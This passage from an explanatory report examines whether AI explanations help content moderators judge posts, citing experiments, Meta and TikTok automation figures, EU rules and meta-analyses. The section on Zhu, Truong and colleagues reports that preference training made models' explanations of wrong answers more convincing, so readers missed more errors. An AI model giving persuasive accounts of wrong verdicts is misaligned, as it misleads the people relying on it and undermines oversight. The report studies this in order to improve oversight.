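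Even with the best format, students left more than half of ChatGPT-5's wrong answers uncorrected. The study had no group working without AI and didn't report decision times, so it can't show whether the explanations would be worth a moderator's time.

### Why the same help failed on visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues also used visual puzzles called RAVEN matrices, in which people choose one of eight pictures to complete a pattern. They divided 100 students into five groups, and the AI was again right on six of ten items. Students scored 24.6% on their own and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. Adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant difference.

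With written explanations from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, students followed 84.2% of right answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones. Students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences in correction rates across the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = .055), and the probabilities came from a different model, so this is only weak evidence that the written explanations made errors harder to spot.

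In a separate test, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Confidence increased only after the explanation, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide when to overrule a model.

The researchers suggest that written explanations suit a verbal task better than a visual one. A student can compare an explanation of an argument with the argument itself, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The models also differed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes miscounted the shapes, so for some puzzles the researchers told it how many there were.

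The instructions to the models may matter just as much. For the LSAT, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options and showed students its explanations unedited, so students could read a comment on the right answer even when the model chose a wrong one. For the puzzles, they asked Claude to explain only its own choice. The helpful LSAT explanations, like the for-and-against arguments about German law, covered the answer that people needed to find.

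Skill could be another reason. Students could solve only a quarter of the puzzles alone, so many probably couldn't judge an explanation even if they read it carefully. The study can't separate these causes because it changed the task, model and type of explanation together.

There is some reason for optimism about hate speech moderation, because it is closer to the LSAT task than to the puzzles: the moderator can check an explanation against the words of the post. But the students solved logic questions with one correct option, had no policy to apply and earned money for each right answer. A moderator who reads comments on every rule would also spend longer on each post.

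### Do better models make errors harder to spot?

More accurate models may give explanations that make their remaining errors harder to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on maths and general-knowledge questions, measuring how well a reader could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the model's reasons. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on this measure, mainly because readers missed more of their wrong answers.

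The researchers also followed two smaller models through training. On school maths problems, explanations from one of them, Tulu 3.1, helped readers catch 71.7% of the model's errors that they had missed without an explanation. After the model was trained further on which answers people prefer, this share fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing.

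However, the "readers" in these comparisons were other AI models. In a check with 19 students, they judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion. Strong models also tend to fail on harder questions, where errors are difficult to spot regardless of the explanation.

Adding notes from a stronger model that had checked each factual claim consistently helped the AI readers, while rewriting the explanations in a clearer style did not. For a moderator, the equivalent might be a warning that a quoted rule doesn't exist or that the tagged words aren't in the post.

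Even if better models make errors harder to spot, they can still reduce the total number of mistakes. In the study of illegal posts, people shown a single wrong suggestion chose the wrong law 54% of the time. At that rate, a model that is wrong about 20 posts in 100 would lead to about 11 wrong decisions on those posts. A model that is wrong about only five could lead to at most five, even if human reviewers corrected none of its errors.

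## Which posts go to the machine and which to people

In the experiments described so far, people judged every post themselves. On a large platform, software judges most posts on its own, so explanations can help moderators only with the rest. Their value depends on how many posts are left, how hard those posts are and how often the model is wrong about them. If a platform automates half of its reviews, tags that save 1.34 seconds per post will save half as much time in total as they would if people reviewed every post.

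### Deciding in advance when to trust a model

One way to divide the work is to have people choose beforehand which of a model's decisions to accept. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this with 240 Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. They wanted something better than letting a model work alone because, when they ran a version of their toxicity model on a subreddit, it flagged so many harmless comments that the moderators asked them to switch it off.

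Each worker searched a collection of comments and wrote at least ten keyword rules. A rule had the form "if a comment contains this word and the model labels it toxic, report it". The platform could then hide the reported comments or send them to a moderator. A quarter of the workers had no model, so their rules reported every comment containing the word, as Reddit's AutoModerator can.

Suppose 200 comments contain the word "parasites". Eighty are toxic, and the rest are about ticks and tapeworms. The model labels 90 of the 200 as toxic, and 72 of those labels are correct.

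| Rule | Comments reported | Toxic | Harmless | Precision | Toxic minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every comment with "parasites" | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% | −40 |
| Report only those the model calls toxic | 90 | 72 | 18 | 80% | 54 |

Precision is the share of reported comments that are toxic. Coverage is the number of comments a rule reaches, which matters because a precise rule about a rare word saves little work. The last column combines the two, and Lai and colleagues used it to set the workers' bonuses. This combined measure leaves out the eight toxic comments that the model missed and toxic comments that contain none of the chosen words.

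A set of rules can also be less precise than the average of its individual rules. If one rule is 90% precise on 10 comments and another is 50% precise on 1,000, their average precision is 70%, but together they report 1,010 comments, of which only 509 (about 50%) are toxic. The researchers measured both average and combined precision.

### Familiar and unfamiliar comments

The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. Half the workers wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments and half for Reddit comments, where the model's F1 was about 0.6, down from about 0.8 on Wikipedia.

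On both sites, the model was more precise with the workers' rules than without them. On Wikipedia, rules that used the model were also more precise than plain keyword rules. On Reddit, the average precision of the two kinds of rule did not differ significantly (p = .864). People there could find words on which the model did better than usual, but using the model with those words had no clear advantage over reporting every comment that contained a well-chosen word.

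Of the 234 workers whose results counted, 149 said they had little or no knowledge of content moderation. Professional moderators might write better rules, with or without a model.

The Reddit results also show the risk of automating a model's high-confidence decisions. Among comments that the model gave at least a 93% probability of being toxic, it was right only 58% of the time. A platform that removed those comments automatically would delete about two harmless ones for every three toxic ones, and no moderator would see an explanation for any of them.

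### Faster rules, but not better ones

The workers who had the model were in three groups. The first saw only its predictions, the second also saw highlights on the words behind each prediction, and the third saw the predictions, the highlights and a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. The highlights came from the model itself, unlike the LIME highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The model first selects some words and then classifies the comment from those words alone.

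Neither kind of explanation produced better rules. People with the list wrote more rules per minute than people who saw only predictions (p = .031), but they were only about as fast as people who had no model. Their rules also overlapped much more with the words the model relied on most, so they probably saved time by taking rules from the list.

On Reddit, showing people the list seems to have done harm. The combined precision of their rules was lower than for people who saw only predictions (p = .028) or had no model (p = .004). Lai and colleagues suspect common but imprecise words such as "fuck", which Reddit users often write in harmless comments. That can't be the whole explanation, because 58.6% of people chose that word both with the list and with only predictions.

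Other words on the list are more likely causes. "Shit" and "idiot" were among the ten words that people who saw the list chose most often, but not among the top ten for people who saw only predictions. Only six of the 15 listed words made the model more precise on Reddit, and "shit" and "idiot" were not among those six.

Explanations carry more risk when people use them to write rules than when they use them to judge individual posts. A moderator who trusts a wrong explanation of one post makes one mistake, but a bad rule applies the same mistake to every matching comment until someone changes it.

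### How Meta changed human review in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its reviewers. Language models have already taken over half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). For some types of content, Meta aims to have AI handle 90% of tasks by the end of 2026.

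Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People will keep making the decisions with the most serious consequences, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys a system only when it consistently does better than the existing process.

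Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests, the new AI systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises the Guardian's interviews with Meta employees, one of whom called the change "really a mess". Employees said the AI often removed posts that broke no rule and struggled with nuance, particularly outside English. Some teams had shrunk to half their former size, and users found it harder to get a mistake corrected.

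Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 on posts in widely spoken languages and 10 on posts in other languages. If AI makes 72 mistakes on the first group of posts and 15 on the second, its total of 87 is 13% lower, but it makes 50% more mistakes in the less common languages. Meta's statement has no breakdown by language or type of violation, so it isn't enough to resolve the disagreement. The employees are likely to hear about failures more often than about posts the AI handled correctly.

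Meta's published error rate doesn't show what share of its removals are wrong. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrong removals at less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Most of that content was never a candidate for removal, and 0.1% of 200 billion posts would be 200 million mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of all content for breaking its rules. If both figures were at their upper limits, one removal in ten would be wrong, but the real share could be higher or lower.

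These error rates are from late 2025, before most of the changes, but they show one way automated mistakes differ from human ones. A single bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for a short time.

### Job cuts at TikTok

TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in July 2026 for the second year running, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). The company did not tell the newspaper how many jobs it had cut in Singapore. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that cuts by TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers. The companies were turning to AI but also moving part of the work elsewhere, so job losses are a poor measure of how many decisions they have automated.

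*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. That leaves fewer than 5.6 million removals, or about 62,000 a day, that didn't begin with automated detection. Moderators must have watched more videos than this, since they also review some that they leave up.

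Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses, and described a stream of pornography, terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. Her account is evidence of what still reaches moderators, but it can't show how often TikTok's software is wrong. It also suggests that much of the remaining work involves video, and none of the experiments tested explanations for video.

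### Do these reviewers see explanations?

Meta doesn't mention in either of its two March documents whether reviewers see a model's reasons for flagging a post. It gives test results for AI systems, sometimes compared with human reviewers, but none for reviewers who can see the AI's reasons. Those reviewers might do better or worse than either the AI or reviewers working alone. We still have to rely on the studies at Snapchat and Google for measurements of how explanations affect working reviewers.

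The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, may provide more information. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced an inquiry in October, for which the Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board asks for public comments on how platforms should route posts, when they should pass them to people, how to prevent made-up output and how to audit the systems. It hopes that language models will give users better explanations, but its questions do not cover explanations for reviewers.

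Meta also tests AI against its reviewers' decisions, and explanations could distort those tests. If experienced reviewers saw the model's reasons before giving their own answers, some would repeat its mistakes, and the model would look more accurate than it is. Reviewers should judge the test posts without the model's help, even if explanations save time in other work.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

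EU law requires platforms to give reasons to users, but not to moderators. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes a post must normally send the user who posted it a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, which law or rule the post broke and why, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automation to find the post or make the decision.

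A wrong reason can therefore do harm even when the verdict is right, because the author may not know what to dispute.

The Act does not require a person to make the first decision. Article 20 requires all but the smallest platforms to accept appeals for at least six months after a decision, and to involve qualified staff in handling them.

Explanations are awkward to use in appeals against removals because the platform has already decided that every post in the queue broke a rule. An explanation of that decision will give reasons for removal even if the decision was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' participants faced the same problem with their flagged tweets. Appeal reviewers might do better if they judged the post before reading the model's reasons, but no one appears to have tested this on appeals.

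Mistakes on appeal could also spread to other posts, because Meta, according to heise, trained its language models partly on human reviewers' earlier appeal decisions.

The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. It does not require them to report how accurate the reasons shown to moderators are. A platform could therefore meet its reporting duties without checking whether those reasons were right.

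### When human involvement is meaningful

A person can be formally in charge of a decision but have little influence on it. In *Factors That Matter*, Mahlow (2026) reviewed research on people and machines making moderation decisions together and identified 14 factors that affect whether human involvement is meaningful. The review also found that academic fields define "human in the loop" very differently, so a platform's use of the phrase reveals little about what its moderators can do.

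Experiments on explanations suggest that reviewers need, at a minimum, time to check the model's reasons and evidence to check them against. Snapchat's moderators could check the tags against the post, but the people in Si and colleagues' experiment who saw only ChatGPT's explanation had no other evidence.

Job cuts could weaken the first condition. If a team loses half its staff, each remaining moderator has less time per post unless AI takes over at least half of the team's work. If AI takes over more than that, moderators have more time per post, though the remaining posts may take longer to judge. Neither Meta's announcements nor its staff's accounts give review times.

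### Are explanations worst on the posts that remain?

Automation may leave moderators with the least reliable explanations. Platforms tend to automate the posts on which a model is most confident, so explanations that defend the wrong verdict are likely to be concentrated among the posts left for people to review.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model is right about 95% of 10,000 posts, and the platform lets it decide the 9,000 on which it is most confident:

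| | Posts | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by the model | 9,000 | 8,910 | 90 | 99% |
| Sent to moderators | 1,000 | 590 | 410 | 59% |
| All posts | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

These numbers are invented, but 59% is close to the accuracy of Jain and colleagues' fact-checking model on the sentences where it was least confident.

The best type of explanation may also change when only some posts go to moderators. In the experiment on reporting illegal posts, people were more accurate with a single suggestion when the advice was right, but more accurate with arguments for and against when it was wrong. If people reacted to advice the same way here, single suggestions would lead to higher accuracy across all 10,000 posts (84.7% compared with 81.6%) but lower accuracy on the 1,000 posts sent to moderators (70.0% compared with 78.7%). A platform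 that tested formats on ordinary posts could easily choose the wrong one for the posts its moderators see.

A better model would not necessarily solve this. Suppose a newer one is wrong about only 100 of the 10,000 posts, 80% fewer than before. The platform applies the model's verdicts to 9,900 posts, including 50 it gets wrong, and sends the other 100 to moderators. Half of the explanations they see now support a wrong verdict. Moderators might reasonably come to ignore the explanations, even though the platform as a whole makes far fewer mistakes.

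All of this is inference, because none of the Meta or TikTok figures above measures how often a model is right about the posts that reach a moderator, or how often its reasons are right. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, cites earlier research finding that the cases left to people are often the most complex and distressing, which supports the first half of the argument. But a distressing video may be easy to judge, and the model may be right about a post that a person finds complex.

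The argument also depends on how a platform chooses posts for review. Meta keeps some decisions for people because of their consequences, and the model may be very reliable on many of those. Ofcom found that Meta also considers how fast a post is spreading and how much harm it could do. A queue built this way would mix easy and hard posts, so explanations would be right more often than in a queue of only the posts the model couldn't decide.

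Clearing harmless posts also changes the mix of posts that moderators see. Meta has used language models to take posts out of review queues when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. In a queue of 350 violations and 650 harmless posts, correctly clearing 400 of the harmless ones would raise the share of violations from 35% to 58%. The remaining 250 harmless posts would be the ones the model rated most likely to break a rule. Moderators used to seeing mostly violations might also be quicker to accept a convincing explanation for removing one of those 250.

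The argument is strongest when the same model sorts the posts and explains them, because it then has to explain the posts it classified with low confidence. If an older classifier does the sorting and a newer language model writes the explanations, the language model may easily handle many posts that were hard for the classifier. "It's nonsense to say that Polish people are nasty" might confuse a classifier that reacts to insults, while a language model could correctly explain that the writer is rejecting the insult. A platform could check this by having moderators judge a random sample of its queue without help, then counting how often the language model's explanations supported the right verdict.

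## What the experiments share and where they differ

The experiments differ most on speed. Tags made Snapchat's moderators 7.4% faster, but crowdworkers took longer with tags, coloured words and written explanations. The results on mistakes are more consistent. When researchers looked at how people responded to a wrong verdict, they usually found that some followed it, though the Snapchat study is again the exception.

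The table compares people who had explanations with people who worked alone, except where noted. An explanation counts as "right" if the verdict it supports is right, because few studies checked the reasons. The table omits Lai and colleagues' experiment because its crowdworkers wrote rules instead of judging posts.

| Study | Participants | Explanation | Share right | Decision time | Accuracy | When the verdict was wrong |
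|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 professional moderators | Tags | 90% (80% with right reasons too) | 1.34 s faster | No significant change | No significant change |
| Carvallo and colleagues | 100 crowdworkers | Intent tags | Not reported | 6.3 s slower | 12 points higher | Not reported |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 283 crowdworkers | Coloured words | 50% | Slower | No significant change | Not reported |
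| Zhang and colleagues | 454 crowdworkers | GPT-3.5's sentences | 83% | 4.4 s slower | 2.4 points higher on hard toxic posts (could be chance) | 16 points lower on one post |
| The same study | The same | Researchers' sentences | 100% | 4.3 s slower | 4.7 points higher | – |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 2,400 crowdworkers | GPT-3's one-sided arguments | 50% | Not reported | Not reported | Ratings moved the wrong way by up to half a point out of five |
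| Si and colleagues | 80 crowdworkers | ChatGPT's explanation | 78% | 1.5 min faster than with passages | 15 points higher | 14 points lower |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | 450 crowdworkers | One suggested law | 50% | About 30 s faster than with arguments for and against (borderline) | 12 points lower than with arguments for and against | 28 points lower than with arguments for and against |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 124 crowdworkers | GPT-4o's label and reasons | 49% | Not reported | No change | People gave up 18 of 48 matching answers |
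| Cohen and colleagues | 80 students | ChatGPT-5's explanation | 60% | Not reported | 24 points higher than with its answer alone | 20 points higher than with its answer alone |

None of the experiments in the table gave professional moderators explanations from a real model. The study of Google's raters comes closest, but it is not in the table because the raters' task was too different.

### How often an explanation has to be right

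Suppose a right explanation raises accuracy by *g* (the gain), a wrong one lowers it by *l* (the loss), and a share *p* of explanations are right. Then

change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × l

This is positive, and explanations help on average, when

p > l / (g + l)

The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues has the figures to work this out. Compared with people who had no help, readers of ChatGPT's explanations gained 26 points when it was right and lost 14 when it was wrong. Compared with people who read Wikipedia passages, they gained 8 and lost 19. The break-even points are

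against no help: 0.14 / (0.26 + 0.14) = 35%

against passages: 0.19 / (0.08 + 0.19) ≈ 70%

Both figures are rough because each group had only 16 people. Based on the printed standard deviations, the true figure could be from about 10% to 60% for the comparison with no help, and from about 40% to 100% for the one with passages. ChatGPT's 78% is comfortably high enough for its explanations to beat no help, but the experiment can't show whether they beat passages.

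Several other experiments allow the same calculation. In the table below, agreeing with a right answer counts as a correct judgment and agreeing with a wrong one as a mistake.

| Explanation | Alternative | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's (Kim and colleagues) | Its answer alone | 11 points | 5 points | 29% |
| ChatGPT's (Si and colleagues) | No help | 26 | 14 | 35% |
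| Claude's arguments in a quiz (Liu and colleagues) | No help | 12 | 15 | 55% |
| ChatGPT's (Si and colleagues) | Wikipedia passages | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B's (Irons and colleagues) | Three passages | 14 | 40 | 74% |
| GPT-4o's (Kim and colleagues) | Links to sources | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| One suggested law (Sekwenz and colleagues) | Arguments for and against | 5 | 28 | 86% |

An explanation can be fairly unreliable and still be more useful than no help, but it has to be right about three quarters of the time to be more useful than evidence people can read for themselves. The three estimates behind that figure agree more closely than studies of this size normally would, so some of the agreement is probably luck, but the gap between the two accuracy thresholds is large. A model that is right 60% of the time, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was on the sentences it rated with least confidence,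 would be more useful than no help but less useful than the evidence.

These figures come from quizzes, fact-checking and a legal form, and the evidence from moderation is weaker. Zhang and colleagues published results for one post that GPT-3.5 explained correctly and one that it explained wrongly, which together give a break-even point of 43%. That number deserves little weight because they picked both posts as illustrations. A break-even point for Snapchat's moderators would not be meaningful, because tags changed their accuracy so little that the gain and the loss could both be zero.

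The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In a queue where software has flagged every post, the loss is extra wrong removals and the gain is extra violations caught. If a platform thinks a wrong removal is three times as bad as a missed violation, it can multiply *l* by three. With the fact-checking figures, this raises the break-even point compared with no help from 35% to 62%.

### The same sum for time

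Time needs one more term, because people spend time reading an explanation whether it is right or wrong. Let *s* be the seconds of thinking that a right explanation saves, *c* the seconds people lose sorting out a wrong one, and *r* the reading time. Then

time saved = p × s − (1 − p) × c − r

and explanations save time on average when

p > (c + r) / (s + c)

Suppose a right explanation saves four seconds of thinking, a wrong one adds three, and moderators read 240 words a minute. These values are invented because no experiment has measured the three quantities separately.

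| Format | Reading time | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | 0.5 s | 50% |
| Eight-word sentence | 2 s | 71% |
| Twenty words of explanation | 5 s | None |

The last format slows people down even if the model never makes a mistake, because reading the explanation takes longer than the thinking it replaces. Something like this probably happened in BiasX, where the researchers' own explanations were always right and still added 4.3 seconds per post. In fact-checking, by contrast, a short explanation replaced ten Wikipedia paragraphs, so it could save far more time.

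### When trust changes with the error rate

People almost certainly react to explanations differently depending on how often the model is wrong, and neither sum accounts for this. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that past errors can make people distrust a system and ignore its good advice.

A general loss of trust weakens the effect of explanations in both directions but need not change the break-even point. If people become half as likely to follow any explanation, the fact-checking gain falls from 26 points to 13 and the loss from 14 to 7, so the break-even point stays at 35%.

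What moves the threshold is how well people tell right explanations from wrong ones. Si and colleagues' participants had some ability to do this. Unaided people were wrong about 39% of the claims that ChatGPT got right, and its explanations removed 26 of those 39 points, or two thirds. When ChatGPT was wrong, its explanations misled a net 29% of those who would otherwise have been right. Had people followed both kinds equally readily, the break-even point would have been 56%:

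0.49 / (0.39 + 0.49) ≈ 56%

People who rarely see errors may stop checking and lose the ability to catch them. Suppose a model improves from 78% to 95% correct, and people trust it so much that nobody catches its mistakes. A wrong explanation would then lower accuracy by 49 points instead of 14. Average accuracy would still be about 22 points higher than with no help, up from 17 with the weaker model. But the people whose posts the model misjudges would lose nearly all the protection that human review was meant to give them.

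None of the experiments in the first table varied only the share of wrong explanations, so we have no good measurement of how quickly moderators would adjust. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people learned only slowly to resist Claude's wrong arguments. Behaviour may also change less than trust does. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people rely on systems partly to save time and effort, and may skip checking when a task demands more than they can manage. A moderator with a quota could distrust the tags and still use them.

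People also respond to cues that are unrelated to reliability. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photos with technical specifications. They followed the advice more often when the screen showed that the photos and specifications pointed to the same answer, even though the AI was, by design, right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. Showing that the two disagreed did not change people's decisions. A matching tag and verdict could sway a moderator in the same way.

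Written explanations raised accuracy in that experiment, apparently because they made people follow the AI more in general. Suppose there are only two possible answers and explanations increase agreement equally for right and wrong advice. Explanations then raise accuracy if the AI is right more than 50% of the time, as with an AI that is right 75% of the time, and lower it if the AI is usually wrong, because each switch to a right answer gains as much as a switch to a wrong one loses.

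### Why tags saved time at Snapchat but not elsewhere

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate one cause, but some possible causes fit the results better than others.

How long people take without help does not sort the studies. Unaided crowdworkers took 10.6 seconds per post in BiasX and 27.0 in Carvallo and colleagues' experiment, and explanations slowed both groups. Snapchat's moderators, who became faster, averaged about 18 seconds, in between the two. (The BiasX figure is a median and the others are averages, but that is unlikely to change the order.)

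The difficulty of the posts doesn't explain the different results any better. Two thirds of the BiasX posts were hard, and Nguyen and colleagues picked tweets that their classifier was unsure about. But Snapchat's moderators also judged difficult posts, and Carvallo and colleagues' crowdworkers were slower with tags even on posts that senior moderators had mostly agreed about.

The format of an explanation clearly matters, because the same moderators at Snapchat saved time when they saw tags but not when they saw the text of the rule. Format can't explain all of the difference between the experiments, since Carvallo and colleagues also used tags and found that they slowed people down. Part of that slowdown may come from the star ratings that people gave on the same screen.

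Errors can slow people down. In the Clickworker experiment, people took five seconds longer with random intent tags than with real ones. At Snapchat, half of the wrong explanations still supported the right verdict, so a moderator could agree with the verdict without working out what was wrong with the tags. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, half of the tweets came with a wrong verdict, and anyone who noticed had to overrule it. This might explain some of the difference in speed between those two studies, but errors can't explain why people in BiasX slowed down even when every explanation was right.

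The remaining explanation is expertise, which fits all the results on moderation. The professionals became faster and the crowdworkers slower. Explanations may speed up professionals more than newcomers, although Calabrese and colleagues expected professionals to benefit less. Someone who already knows what "dehumanising comparison" means can use the tag at a glance, while a newcomer has to work out both the tag and the rule.

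But the expert moderators also had more practice. Snapchat's moderators judged 800 posts with tags, the first 20 as a warm-up. Nguyen and colleagues' participants judged 12 tweets in total, fewer than in that warm-up. BiasX gave each person 30 posts, and Carvallo and colleagues' study gave each about 63. Crowdworkers might also have become faster if they had kept going for four hours.

Most likely, then, tags save time for people who know the categories and are used to the display, and longer explanations slow people down unless they save them from reading something even longer. To separate the effects of training and practice, researchers would have to give professionals and crowdworkers the same posts with the same tags for several hours.

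### The wider evidence on people and AI

Researchers have pooled hundreds of experiments on people who make decisions with AI, mostly outside moderation. They express each effect in standard deviations to combine studies that use different measures. In Si and colleagues' experiment, for example, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 10 percentage points, so an effect of 0.5 standard deviations would be about 5 points.

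*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people managed 55%, and people with the AI's help reached 69%. An AI was also 73% accurate at classifying birds, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

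The fact-checking experiment fits this pattern, since people given ChatGPT's explanations did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone. Carvallo and colleagues' crowdworkers are an exception, because with intent tags they beat a classifier that was slightly better than unaided people.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later paper by the same team, presents a meta-analysis that AI agents update automatically. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and finds similar results. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but still fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

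The two analyses disagree about explanations and crowdworkers. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference based on either the presence of an explanation or the type of participant. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, and that crowdworkers gained less than others. The crowdworker result is weak evidence that expertise matters at Snapchat. The researchers compared different experiments with each other, tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and call these results exploratory. They also measured the gain against people without AI, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answer.

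A better test compares people who see a verdict and an explanation with people who see only the verdict. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference between the two groups, but it covered only nine articles. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27 and found that people who had AI with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who had AI without explanations by only 0.09. If scores vary as much as they did in the fact-checking experiment, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations is about one percentage point.

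Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was only 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. The effects of highlights, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly. Most of the benefit appears to come from the AI's verdict, much as the label without an explanation accounted for most of the effect in Danry and colleagues' study of headlines. Haag examined only accuracy, so this result doesn't conflict with the time saved at Snapchat.

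In a moderation experiment that Schemmer and colleagues included, Carton and colleagues asked people to judge whether online comments were toxic. Accuracy was 54.4% without help, 52.5% with a model's verdict, and between 51.8% and 52.6% when the model also highlighted words or passages. The averages hardly differed, but explanations tended to make people miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Carton and colleagues suspected that people were paying less attention to the text that wasn't highlighted.
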